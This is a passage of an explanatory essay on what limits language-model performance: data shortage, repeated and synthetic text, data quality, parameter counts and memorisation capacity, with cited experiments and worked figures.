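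A long flat stretch in a large language model's overall loss is unlikely to be caused by the model not yet having learned one skill, because one skill hardly affects the average. The sudden drops that researchers have seen in the loss on real text came early in training and involved abilities needed for almost every passage. If the loss flattens late in training, a better first guess is a shortage of text or parameters, or a fault in the training settings.

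A model can also change suddenly without a visible change in its loss. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) report that the words a very small model produced changed abruptly, with no sign of this in the loss. They tested only one model. In the numerical example above, learning the hundredth skill lowers the average loss by only 0.00004.

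## What happens when there is too little training text

If a developer keeps enlarging a model but has no more text to train it on, the parameter term in the scaling law shrinks towards zero. The loss then approaches the irreducible loss plus the data term:

L(∞, D) = E + B/D^β

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the limit for one billion tokens is 1.69 + 410.7/(10⁹)^0.28. The denominator is about 331, so the data term is 1.24 and the limit is 2.93. For a trillion tokens, the data term falls to 0.18 and the limit to 1.87. The table shows the same calculation with the unrounded constants and with the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

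| Training tokens | Published constants | Unrounded constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.93 | 2.81 | 2.88 |
| 10 billion | 2.34 | 2.27 | 2.28 |
| 100 billion | 2.03 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 1 trillion | 1.87 | 1.85 | 1.90 |

The limits differ by at most 0.12, but the estimated amount that a developer with a trillion tokens could still gain from more text is 0.18 with the published constants and half that, 0.09, with the refit.

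All of these limits are extrapolations. The DeepMind runs used 5 to 500 billion tokens, so the first and last rows lie outside their range, and no run came close to the unlimited number of parameters that the limits assume. The formula also fits badly when there are very few tokens per parameter, and that ratio falls towards zero as a model grows without limit on a fixed text. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five runs with the lowest ratios, under 0.4 tokens per parameter, out of their main fit because their losses were far too high.

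Another problem is that the formula adds the effects of text and size separately, so it predicts that a given shortage of text raises every model's loss by the same amount. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million tokens of text. They found that having less text raised the loss of larger models more. The limits in the table are therefore rough estimates of the loss a very large model would reach after reading its text once, and may be too optimistic for small collections.

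### How much text different abilities need

We can't tell from a limit on the average loss which abilities a model lacks. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared a public model trained on about 30 billion words with models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, three models for each amount. All were versions of RoBERTa, which, like BERT, fills in hidden words.

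Models needed the least text to learn grammar. On the BLiMP grammar test, models trained on 100 million words came within 9 percentage points of human accuracy, and training on 300 times as much text raised their accuracy by only 6 more points. Models learned agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, almost entirely within the first 10 million words, since nearly every sentence contains an example. They needed up to 100 million words to learn questions in which a word like "what" belongs with a distant verb. Even the largest model never reliably learned some subtle distinctions, such as the one between "Nobody ate more than two cookies", which is acceptable, and "Nobody ate at least two cookies", which is odd.

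Commonsense knowledge took much more text to learn. In a Winograd task, the model must use knowledge of the world to work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores on this task rose noticeably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. On most of five broader tests of language understanding, scores improved fastest beyond a billion words and had not clearly levelled off at 30 billion. The Winograd scores were noisy. The model trained on 30 billion words had also read news and web pages that the others hadn't, so part of its advantage may come from the kind of text rather than the amount.

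The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, continues to test the lower end of this range. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits this year's two standard tracks to 10 million and 100 million words. Entrants may train on the text up to ten times, and the rules don't cap computing power, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

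*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models that learn during training how to split words into pieces. The table compares the best of them on the 100-million-word track with the organisers' GPT-2 baseline.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 baseline | Best new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 50.0 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| COMPS (properties of things) | 50.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| EWoK (basic world knowledge) | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
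| PIQA (physical common sense) | 37.5 | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| Entity tracking | 20.0 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

Six years after Zhang's experiments, models trained on this much text still learn a good deal of grammar but little about the world. The EWoK and entity-tracking scores appear noisy, so small differences on those tests mean little. But no model scores far above guessing on any of the four tests below BLiMP.

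Early doubters expected language models in general to produce fluent grammar with little understanding behind it. That description is accurate for models trained on 100 million words. Zhang's results suggest that training on more text takes a model beyond this state without any change to its design.

### When memorising is cheaper than learning the rule

Too little text can also change the kind of solution a network learns. Gwern argued that a network will learn to add once a general procedure takes up less space than a table of memorised sums. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) measured where this happens in one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, a task with only 12,769 possible sums.

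The explanation depends on weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large parameters:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

The prediction loss falls as a network becomes more confident in correct answers, but greater confidence usually takes larger parameters, which increase the penalty. If two methods both get every training example right, training will therefore favour the one that reaches the same confidence with smaller parameters.

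A memorised table has to grow with each new example, but a general rule already covers the examples to come. Varma and colleagues tested both claims. In networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorised, the parameters needed for a given confidence grew with the number of examples. In networks that had learned the rule, the number of examples made no difference. There must therefore be a critical data size at which the two methods need equally large parameters. Memorising needs smaller parameters than the rule below this size and larger ones above it.

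The theory predicts that a network will lose a rule it has already learned if its training data shrinks enough. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until they answered perfectly, then continued training on a subset of those sums. When the subset was large enough, the networks kept the rule. Below a certain size, accuracy on the sums left out collapsed to nearly zero, although the training data contained nothing new that contradicted the rule. The change was sharp and occurred at the same size regardless of the strength of the weight decay. The theory predicts this too, because the strength of the penalty doesn't affect which method needs smaller weights.

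They also trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, a little above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling accuracy, apparently because they mixed the two methods. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before improving.

It isn't clear how far this applies to language. The sharp change depends on a network having only two methods, memorising, which it learns quickly, and a rule, which it learns more slowly. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to contain many methods that vary in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. The theory also doesn't fully explain why grokking, the switch from memorising to a rule, sometimes happens without weight decay.

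If something similar does happen in language, though, each skill would have its own critical amount of text. Trillions of tokens could include plenty of examples of common arithmetic but too few of an obscure branch of law, so the same model could have learned the rule for the arithmetic and only memorised cases for the law. Gwern's optimism about general rules and Marcus's complaint about memorised cases could then each be right about different subjects.

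The result also bears on a more recent proposal by Gwern, which Goedecke summarises in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*. The proposal is that current models generalise worse than people because they always have something new to memorise. Gwern suggests training an enormous model, perhaps with a hundred trillion parameters, on a small collection of text until it has to find deeper rules. But Varma's networks learned the rule because they had enough data, and lost it when they had too little. A smaller collection might therefore encourage memorising, and nobody knows how small is too small for language. Goedecke notes that BabyLM has run for four years without a leap in generalisation, and that a 9-billion-parameter model trained on limited data didn't make one either. He expects Gwern to reply that these models were all far too small.

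### Training on the same text repeatedly

The obvious response to a shortage of text is to reuse it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and his colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs (passes through the text). An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion different tokens.

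To describe how the benefit fades, they replaced D in the scaling law with an effective amount of text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes are then worth as much as 3.7 times the original amount of fresh text, and sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times. A hundred passes are worth 16 times, which is the limit for any amount of repetition.

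Under this formula repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice, it can do harm, because a model that memorises its training text gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, and acknowledged that their formula didn't cover it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the harm as a separate term, the simplest form of which is

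P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with each extra pass over the text, and it grows faster when the model is large or the collection of text is small. To test a fuller version of the formula, researchers used it and two older formulas to choose models for the same text and compute, then trained those models. The results below are for 500 million unique tokens.

| Compute (operations) | Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
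|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | Hoffmann | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | Lovelace | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Hoffmann | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Lovelace | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Doubling the compute made the model worse with Hoffmann's formula, which treats repeated text as new, but still improved it with the corrected formula.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by comparing each run that used it with a matching run on fresh text. On its second reading, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. When training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. Repeating one part of the text several times before moving to the next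 gave a much higher loss than spreading the repeats out.

Their fit also shows saturation in the strict sense. With half a billion unique tokens, it predicts the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters trained for about five passes over the text, and a higher loss for a larger model or more passes. But Chai and Xiong kept the same training settings throughout, and better settings can substantially change the best model size and number of passes.

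Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go if text were limited and compute were not. They took 200 million tokens of web text and began with the usual method of adding parameters and passes. It reached a loss of 3.75 at best, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then adjusted the weight decay for each size. The largest models needed over 30 times the usual strength, and with it the loss fell steadily as models grew, along the curve

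L(N) = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. The usual method had got no lower than 3.75 at any size. With stronger weight decay, larger models kept improving on the same text, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Strong weight decay had a similar effect in Lovelace's experiments, where it cut the harm from repetition by about 70%.

The next improvement came from training several models on the same text with different seeds and averaging their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss together than 3.43, the lowest the curve predicts for a single model of any size, probably because separately trained networks learn different useful patterns. Kim and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17, and that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match this. That estimate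 extrapolates first the number of models and then their size. The best group they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text.

A badly chosen training setting can easily look like a limit of the text or the model's design. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens, make better use of scarce text than next-token models. Xu and colleagues reproduced the gap on 100 million tokens, with losses of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for next-token prediction. With strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for next-token prediction. The diffusion figure is only an upper bound on that model's loss, so this small difference doesn't show which is better. Hiding some tokens during ordinary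 next-token training still helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

Repeating the text and using better settings both seem to have the same effect as multiplying the amount of text, without changing how slowly loss falls as more is added. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. For all three methods, the loss above the floor, which is the part that more text could remove, fell roughly as the amount of text to the power −0.23 or −0.24. At that rate, a gain equivalent to having five times as much text removes about a third of this loss.

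### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that if current trends continue, developers will be training models on roughly all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers who overtrain would reach that point slightly earlier. Overtraining means using much more text per parameter than Hoffmann's formula recommends, to get a small model that takes little compute to run.

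Such dates depend heavily on what counts as usable text. Muennighoff and colleagues cited an earlier estimate from the same group that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Developers kept training larger models after that, partly because they could draw on a broader range of text.

Demand for training text seems to be outgrowing the supply, but it is less clear when the supply will fall short. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by only 3%. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing parameters and text by the same factor, so four times the compute calls for twice the text. At that rate, demand for text would double every year.

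On these figures, training on the same text four times would postpone the shortage by about two years, and the 5.17-fold gain would postpone it by a little over two more. The two delays can be added together because Kim's team measured the gain against a method that already repeated its text. However, the team's largest text collection was about a ten-thousandth of the size of Llama 3's, and the gain requires models far larger than usual for the amount of text.

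Most of the world's languages already have too little training text. Developers of a model in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian may have on the order of 100 million tokens left after filtering a standard web collection, about the amount used in the BabyLM experiments. They can partly compensate by adding other kinds of text. In Muennighoff's English experiments, adding Python code gave up to the same benefit as doubling the English text, even on tests that involved no programming.

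### What synthetic text can add

Developers can also train on synthetic text, which is written by a model. This seems unlikely to help, because the text can't contain any information about the world that the model didn't get from its own training. Earlier studies also found that models trained on other models' output can deteriorate.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless found a gain when they trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million tokens, had it generate more text, and trained a new model of the same size on the real and generated text together. The new model was much better than the old one, and its loss matched the 3.43 they had estimated for a single model of unlimited size. They had to include the real text to avoid deterioration. The method may work for the same reason that averaging several models does, because the new model learns some patterns from the old one and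 others on its own.

A single 300-million-parameter model trained on text generated by a group of eight models kept 83% of the group's advantage. A developer therefore needs the extra computing power only during training and can run a small model afterwards. Another approach is to have a model reword real documents. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) explores joining several rewordings of a document into one long text.

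Synthetic text of this kind helps a model learn more from the original collection but adds no new information to it. It should help most with general patterns, which a model can learn better from varied wording, and least with rare facts, since a generated document can't supply the date of a battle if the original collection doesn't include it. This limit is less strict when a stronger model writes the text, because its output includes things it learned from other sources, or when a program can check the output, as with arithmetic and code.

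### Better text instead of more text

More than the amount of text has changed since GPT-2. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate improvements in text from improvements in models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, text selected from the whole web by a program trained to recognise useful text.

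The comparison used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text gave the same score with 12.0 times less compute, and the newer model recipes with 3.7 times less. The two gains hardly depended on each other, since adding a separate effect for text and for model explained 88% of the variation in scores.

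That budget is about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's, and there are good reasons to expect a different ratio in large models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one may be able to learn from messy text as well. They also think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory. Small runs can't measure that benefit. The tests may also favour the newer text, because the program that selected it searched for text that improves model performance, which is often measured with easy question-answering tests.

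Even so, the result makes it harder to attribute all the progress since GPT-2 to more text and parameters. A developer who is short of text can still gain by selecting it better, but selection leaves less of it. If a filter keeps a tenth of the web, the model has to go through that tenth ten times to train for as long, which brings the harm from repetition that Lovelace and Chai measured. Patel and Han add that there is a limit to how much selection can improve a fixed collection. They expect progress in pretraining to stall if synthetic text can't extend the collection, though they have no evidence that this is happening and did not test synthetic text.

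### Whether learning needs more text than exists

Gwern listed the doubt that the subtle regularities of language might be too rare and too noisy to learn, even from all the text in the world. For abilities such as commonsense reasoning about pronouns, the evidence is against this. Zhang's models began to improve on these abilities between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training text, and Meta had hundreds of times as much text for Llama 3.

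The scaling law also suggests that even an endless supply of similar text would barely lower the average loss. At 15 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.08 with Hoffmann's published constants and 0.03 with the refit, though both figures extrapolate thirtyfold beyond the longest DeepMind runs. More text could still lower the loss a great deal in subjects that make up a tiny share of the text, so a version of the doubt still applies to them. If only a few hundred written examples of a skill exist, a model may need more than people have ever produced to learn it.

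How much text a skill needs also depends on the learner. A 13-year-old who has heard about 100 million words can reason about the physical world, while BabyLM models trained on that many words perform close to chance. LeCun would say that the child learned most of this by seeing and touching. Goedecke is unconvinced because people who are blind or deaf don't have much less general intelligence. If he is right, current training methods fail to learn most of what text could teach.

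One of Kim's experiments supports that view on a modest scale. The team continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, repeating the text and averaging eight models. Together, the eight models scored 40.6% across three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the standard way on the full collection of 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

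## What happens when the model has too few parameters

A developer who overtrains a small model has the opposite shortage, with plenty of text but few parameters. GPT-3 and Gopher read only one or two tokens per parameter in training, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, and Chinchilla read 20. With about 15 trillion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 read nearly 1,900. If a developer kept adding text to a model of fixed size, the data term in the scaling law would vanish and the loss would approach

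L(N, ∞) = E + A/N^α

With the published constants, the parameter term for a model with 100 million parameters is 406.4/(10⁸)^0.34, or about 0.77, which makes the limit about 2.46.

| Parameters | Parameter term, published | Limit, published | Parameter term, refit | Limit, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.77 | 2.46 | 0.80 | 2.61 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 2.04 | 0.36 | 2.17 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 1.85 | 0.16 | 1.98 |
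| 100 billion | 0.07 | 1.76 | 0.07 | 1.89 |

The limits differ by about 0.13 because Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a higher irreducible loss. The parameter terms barely differ, so we know the possible gain from a larger model much better than the gain from more text. Halving the parameter term takes seven to eight times as many parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this term is 0.17 with either set of constants, while the data term is 0.08 or 0.03, depending on the set. Llama's text and tokenizer differ from DeepMind's, so these numbers are only a guide, but they suggest that the model is short of parameters rather than text.

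Like the earlier limits for a fixed amount of text, these are extrapolations far beyond the runs DeepMind used to fit the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the DeepMind runs that used less compute and tested it on runs with up to 50 times as much. The predictions became worse as the difference in compute grew.

### Small models that get worse with more text

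In the formula, extra text always helps, though by less and less. But Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found that extra text seemed to harm some small models. They measured the loss of the Pythia models at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss fell to a minimum and then rose, even on text from the training collection. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% at its best point to 73.4% at the end of training.

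Small models may stop improving because their final layer is too narrow. The hidden state that reaches this layer is a list of d numbers, where d is the network's width. The layer holds d weights for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching weight and adds up the products. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

Suppose the width is 1 and the weights are 1 for "tea", 0 for "coffee" and −1 for "milk". If the network's single number is positive, "tea" has the highest score, and if it's negative, "milk" does. No number puts "coffee" first, however well the rest of the network processes the sentence. Greater width removes this problem, but with width d the scores can still vary in only d independent ways, while the vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens.

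Godey and colleagues tested how much width text requires by taking the outputs of larger trained models and fitting new final layers restricted to a chosen number of dimensions. Predictions became noticeably worse below about 1,000 dimensions, regardless of model size. They also recorded which tokens followed each sequence of four tokens in real text, and found that compressing those records without appreciable error took 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions. But a rough approximation increases the loss only slightly, so models with a few thousand dimensions can still predict well.

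The final layers of the small Pythia models also changed at about the time the models' loss began to rise. The layers had been using their available directions more and more evenly, but then one direction abruptly came to dominate. The hidden states became nearly parallel, which Gopalani and Hu also saw during plateaus early in training.

The experiment with restricted layers shows that a narrow final layer raises the loss, but not that it makes the loss turn upwards late in training. The evidence for that second claim is mainly the timing in one family of models. The bottleneck comes from the model's design as well as its size, because a developer could widen a model without adding parameters by using fewer layers. Godey and colleagues doubt that this would be worthwhile, because earlier studies found depth important.

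Width may matter in the rest of the network too. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu argues that a language model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. This interference adds a term to the loss that is inversely proportional to the width. If developers add layers in step with width, the number of parameters, N, grows roughly as the cube of the width, so this term falls as N^(−1/3). DeepMind's fitted exponent of 0.34 is close to 1/3, though the match could be a coincidence.

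### How much a parameter can store

Total size also limits how much a network can remember. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with made-up people. They chose each person's details, such as birthplace, at random and described them in varied sentences. A model can't work out random details from a pattern, so it has to store them, and the number of possible values determines how much information each detail contains.

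| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.6 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

A model that knows nothing about someone's birth city has a loss of 7.6 bits on it, and a model that is certain of the right city has none. If a model gives the right city a probability of 25%, its loss is 2 bits, so it has stored 5.6. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the loss on names and details, since the wording around them isn't knowledge. For M people and N parameters, with losses in bits per person,

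bits per parameter = M × [(27.3 − name loss) + (47.6 − detail loss)] / N

The 27.3 is log₂ of 160 million, the number of possible names. Even a perfect model can't predict whose biography will come next, so its name loss is log₂ M, where M is the number of people. For 10 million people that is 23.3, so knowing which names exist lowers the loss by 4 bits per person.

Among models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, trained until each fact had come up 1,000 times, the best stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. When the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. The number of bits stored per parameter hardly depended on depth, width or the variety of transformer, but it fell to about 1 when each fact came up only 100 times.

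Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure in *How much do language models memorize?*, using data that contained no facts or sentences. They used strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048, so every string held 704 bits. As they added strings, the total a model stored rose to a ceiling, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

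Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the lower estimate from the loss and used quantization, which means rounding the parameters to fewer bits, as a separate check. Morris and colleagues mistakenly say that the estimate came from quantization. A better explanation for the gap is that the two teams counted different things. The biography models also had to use parameters on sentence forms, which the estimate didn't count, and they stored the details in a way that let them answer questions after further training, whereas models trained on random strings only had to repeat them word for word.

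The amount of repetition also differed. A model in the random-string experiment read about 2 billion strings during training, so if the set contained 36,000 strings, each one appeared more than 50,000 times. With 8 million strings, each appeared only about 250 times, and one model stored little more than half its usual amount. Neither team tested how much of the gap repetition explains.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold 2 billion bits. That is enough for about 250 million details about 42 million of the made-up people, not counting their names. If each detail came up only 100 times in training, the model would hold half as many. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 5 million random strings, or about 330 million tokens. Real facts often take less space than random ones because some facts help predict others. For example, someone born in Lyon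 is likely to have studied in France.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They put the two sources at 20.5 billion words together and assume, without measuring it, that they contain under 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits a word. Lu and colleagues estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a public database with many obscure entries, would take about a trillion parameters. Developers have already built models of both sizes.

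Running out of storage can even help a model trained on ordinary text. Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages and found that they memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. Predictions on new text got worse as the amount of training text approached that point. Beyond it, they improved quickly, and the models retained less about individual passages. One explanation is that a full network can only store more by using what passages have in common, which is close to Gwern's argument about addition. By their measure of capacity, the 8-billion-parameter Llama could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, so it has to rely almost entirely on general patterns and on material that recurs.

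### Facts too rare for a small model

A small model may fail to learn facts that it has ample room to store. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 similar biographies into web text, at a fixed share of between 10% and 40%, and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. Models below a critical size recalled almost none of the biographical details, while slightly larger ones recalled more than 60%. The critical size was smaller when biographies made up more of the mix.

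Storage alone can't explain this. The biographies contain about 15 million bits, at just under 50 bits each, and a 70-million-parameter model should have room for 140 million. But when biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the training mix, a model of that size learned almost nothing about them. Gu and colleagues trained it for 16 times as long with biographies at 20% of the mix, until each one had appeared about 3,000 times, and its recall was still close to zero.

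They explain the result as competition for space. Suppose that biographies are a share r of the mix and that any one detail accounts for a share p of the biography text. Using one more bit of capacity on biographies then lowers the overall loss by r × p. Using it on web text lowers the loss by (1 − r) times the slope of the web loss curve. If the web loss for capacity M is C + A/M^α, that slope is

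αA / M^(α+1)

A small model hasn't yet learned even the common patterns in web text, so using all its capacity on web text reduces the loss most. As the model grows, each extra bit of capacity used on web text helps less, until a bit used on biographies reduces the loss more. All the biographies are equally common, so they become worth storing at the same model size, and recall jumps. The loss on biographies also changes suddenly, so the jump isn't caused by how recall is scored. Unlike in the quanta model, where a network learns a skill once it has seen enough examples, the biographies' share of the training mix matters here, and a longer run may not help.

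The calculation predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model can learn a fact falls with model size M as 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues tested this with biographies of varying frequency and measured an exponent of 1.15; the predicted value was 1.28. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Similarly, within the open model families Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, larger models generally give reliable answers about less popular subjects.

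Real training collections contain facts of every frequency, so a model should cross many small thresholds instead of one large one. Biographies also made up a very high share of the training text in the experiment, whereas Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the text used for OLMo 2. But the same kind of jump appeared when Gu and colleagues replaced the biographies with a mathematical skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points. A developer who tests a small model on a rare subject may therefore learn almost nothing about how a larger model would perform.

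The developer can also lower the threshold without enlarging the model. When Gu and colleagues removed half of a set of 1.28 million biographies, so that the rest came up twice as often, a 410-million-parameter model's recall of the whole set rose from near zero to 37%. When they added compressed versions of the main facts to real Wikipedia biographies, lengthening the text by 30%, the model learned about 20 times as many facts.

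Allen-Zhu and Li got a similar improvement by labeling the useful text. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. It fell by only a factor of 2 when every useful passage began with a label, much as a web address might identify Wikipedia. Unlike Gu's web text, the junk did little harm once each fact had appeared 1,000 times, probably because it contained little worth learning in place of the facts.

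### Small models trained on simple stories

If a small model does poorly because its training text is too broad, it should do better on narrower text. Eldan and Li (2023) asked in *TinyStories* whether models of about 125 million parameters wrote incoherent English because the language was too complex for them or because their training text covered too much. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would know. To vary the stories, they included three random words from a list of about 1,500 in each request.

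They trained models with 1 million to 80 million parameters on these stories and gave the models the beginnings of about 50 new stories to complete. GPT-4 graded the completions out of 10.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency with the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, width 64, 8 layers | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| TinyStories, width 128, 8 layers | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| TinyStories, width 256, 8 layers | 7.7 | 8.0 |
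| TinyStories, width 768, 8 layers | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

The model with a width of 256 has fewer than 10 million parameters, but it scored well above a GPT-2 with 774 million. Godey and colleagues saw predictions suffer below 1,000 dimensions, and this model has only 256. Simple stories probably need fewer dimensions, and Eldan and Li kept only the 10,000 most common tokens in the vocabulary.

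Some abilities needed larger models than others. Grammar levelled off first, while consistency improved most between widths of 64 and 128. Knowledge of simple facts depended more on width, and keeping track of characters depended more on the number of layers. In one test, Lily likes cats and dogs, and her mother has refused to get her a dog. A model with 2.5 million parameters had Lily ask her mother for a dog again, while one with 33 million had her ask her father for a cat.

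The comparison favours the small models because GPT-2 learned from general web pages but had to continue children's stories, and because the grader, GPT-4, had helped to write the stories the small models learned from. The stories also use simpler language than general web pages, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of breadth from that of complexity. It does show that a few million parameters are enough to produce coherent paragraphs, whereas a study of GPT-2 alone would have suggested that hundreds of millions or more were needed.

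### What newer small models have gained, and what they haven't

Models trained on broad text have also become more capable for their size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes an estimate, known as the Densing Law, that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. It gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU. This tenfold gain over three years is large, but it means doubling about every eleven months, which is much slower than the law implies. At the law's rate, a 2026 model could match a 2023 model more than 1,000 times its size.

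Better text and longer training account for part of this, but neither increases the number of facts a model can hold. Li therefore wrote 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, such as the year an obscure institution was founded, and tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. For models of a given size, it rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the Densing Law would have implied 1.29 points a month.

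The method somewhat exaggerates the link with size. Li discarded questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, so the remaining questions favour larger models. Even so, the contrast with MMLU is what we would expect from the storage experiments. Better training can let a network reason or follow instructions with fewer parameters, but a random fact still takes up the same number of bits. A small model can often compensate by looking up facts about obscure subjects that it doesn't remember.

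### Whether useful models would have to be impossibly large

Gwern thought a network might learn only surface signals until it was far larger than anything developers could build. The evidence is now against this for most of what people wanted from language models. Whether a model is too small depends on how much its training text covers. A model with 10 million parameters can write coherent children's stories, and a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026 can match the exam scores of a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. In DeepMind's loss formula, the parameter term is only about 0.03 at a trillion parameters, though that is a long extrapolation.

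The doubt is still partly justified for rare material. At the rate Gu and colleagues measured, learning something a thousand times rarer takes about 400 times as many parameters. If a model with a billion parameters can only just learn a particular fact, a fact a thousand times rarer needs a model with about 400 billion, which developers can build. A fact a million times rarer would need about 160 trillion. For knowledge that scarce, adding more of it to the training text would be far cheaper than building a model large enough to learn it from the existing mix.

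## What happens when the architecture cannot represent or learn the task

More text and more parameters can't help a network whose design rules out the solution. Gwern worried that the transformer design might rule out abstraction, and that transformers would stop improving however large developers made them. A design can fail in three ways, which can look equally flat on a test score but have different remedies. If no setting of the parameters computes the right answer, the network needs a different design. If such a setting exists but training never reaches it, the network needs different training. If training would reach it only with more compute than anyone can afford, developers may only need to wait until compute is cheaper.

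### What a transformer can compute before it answers

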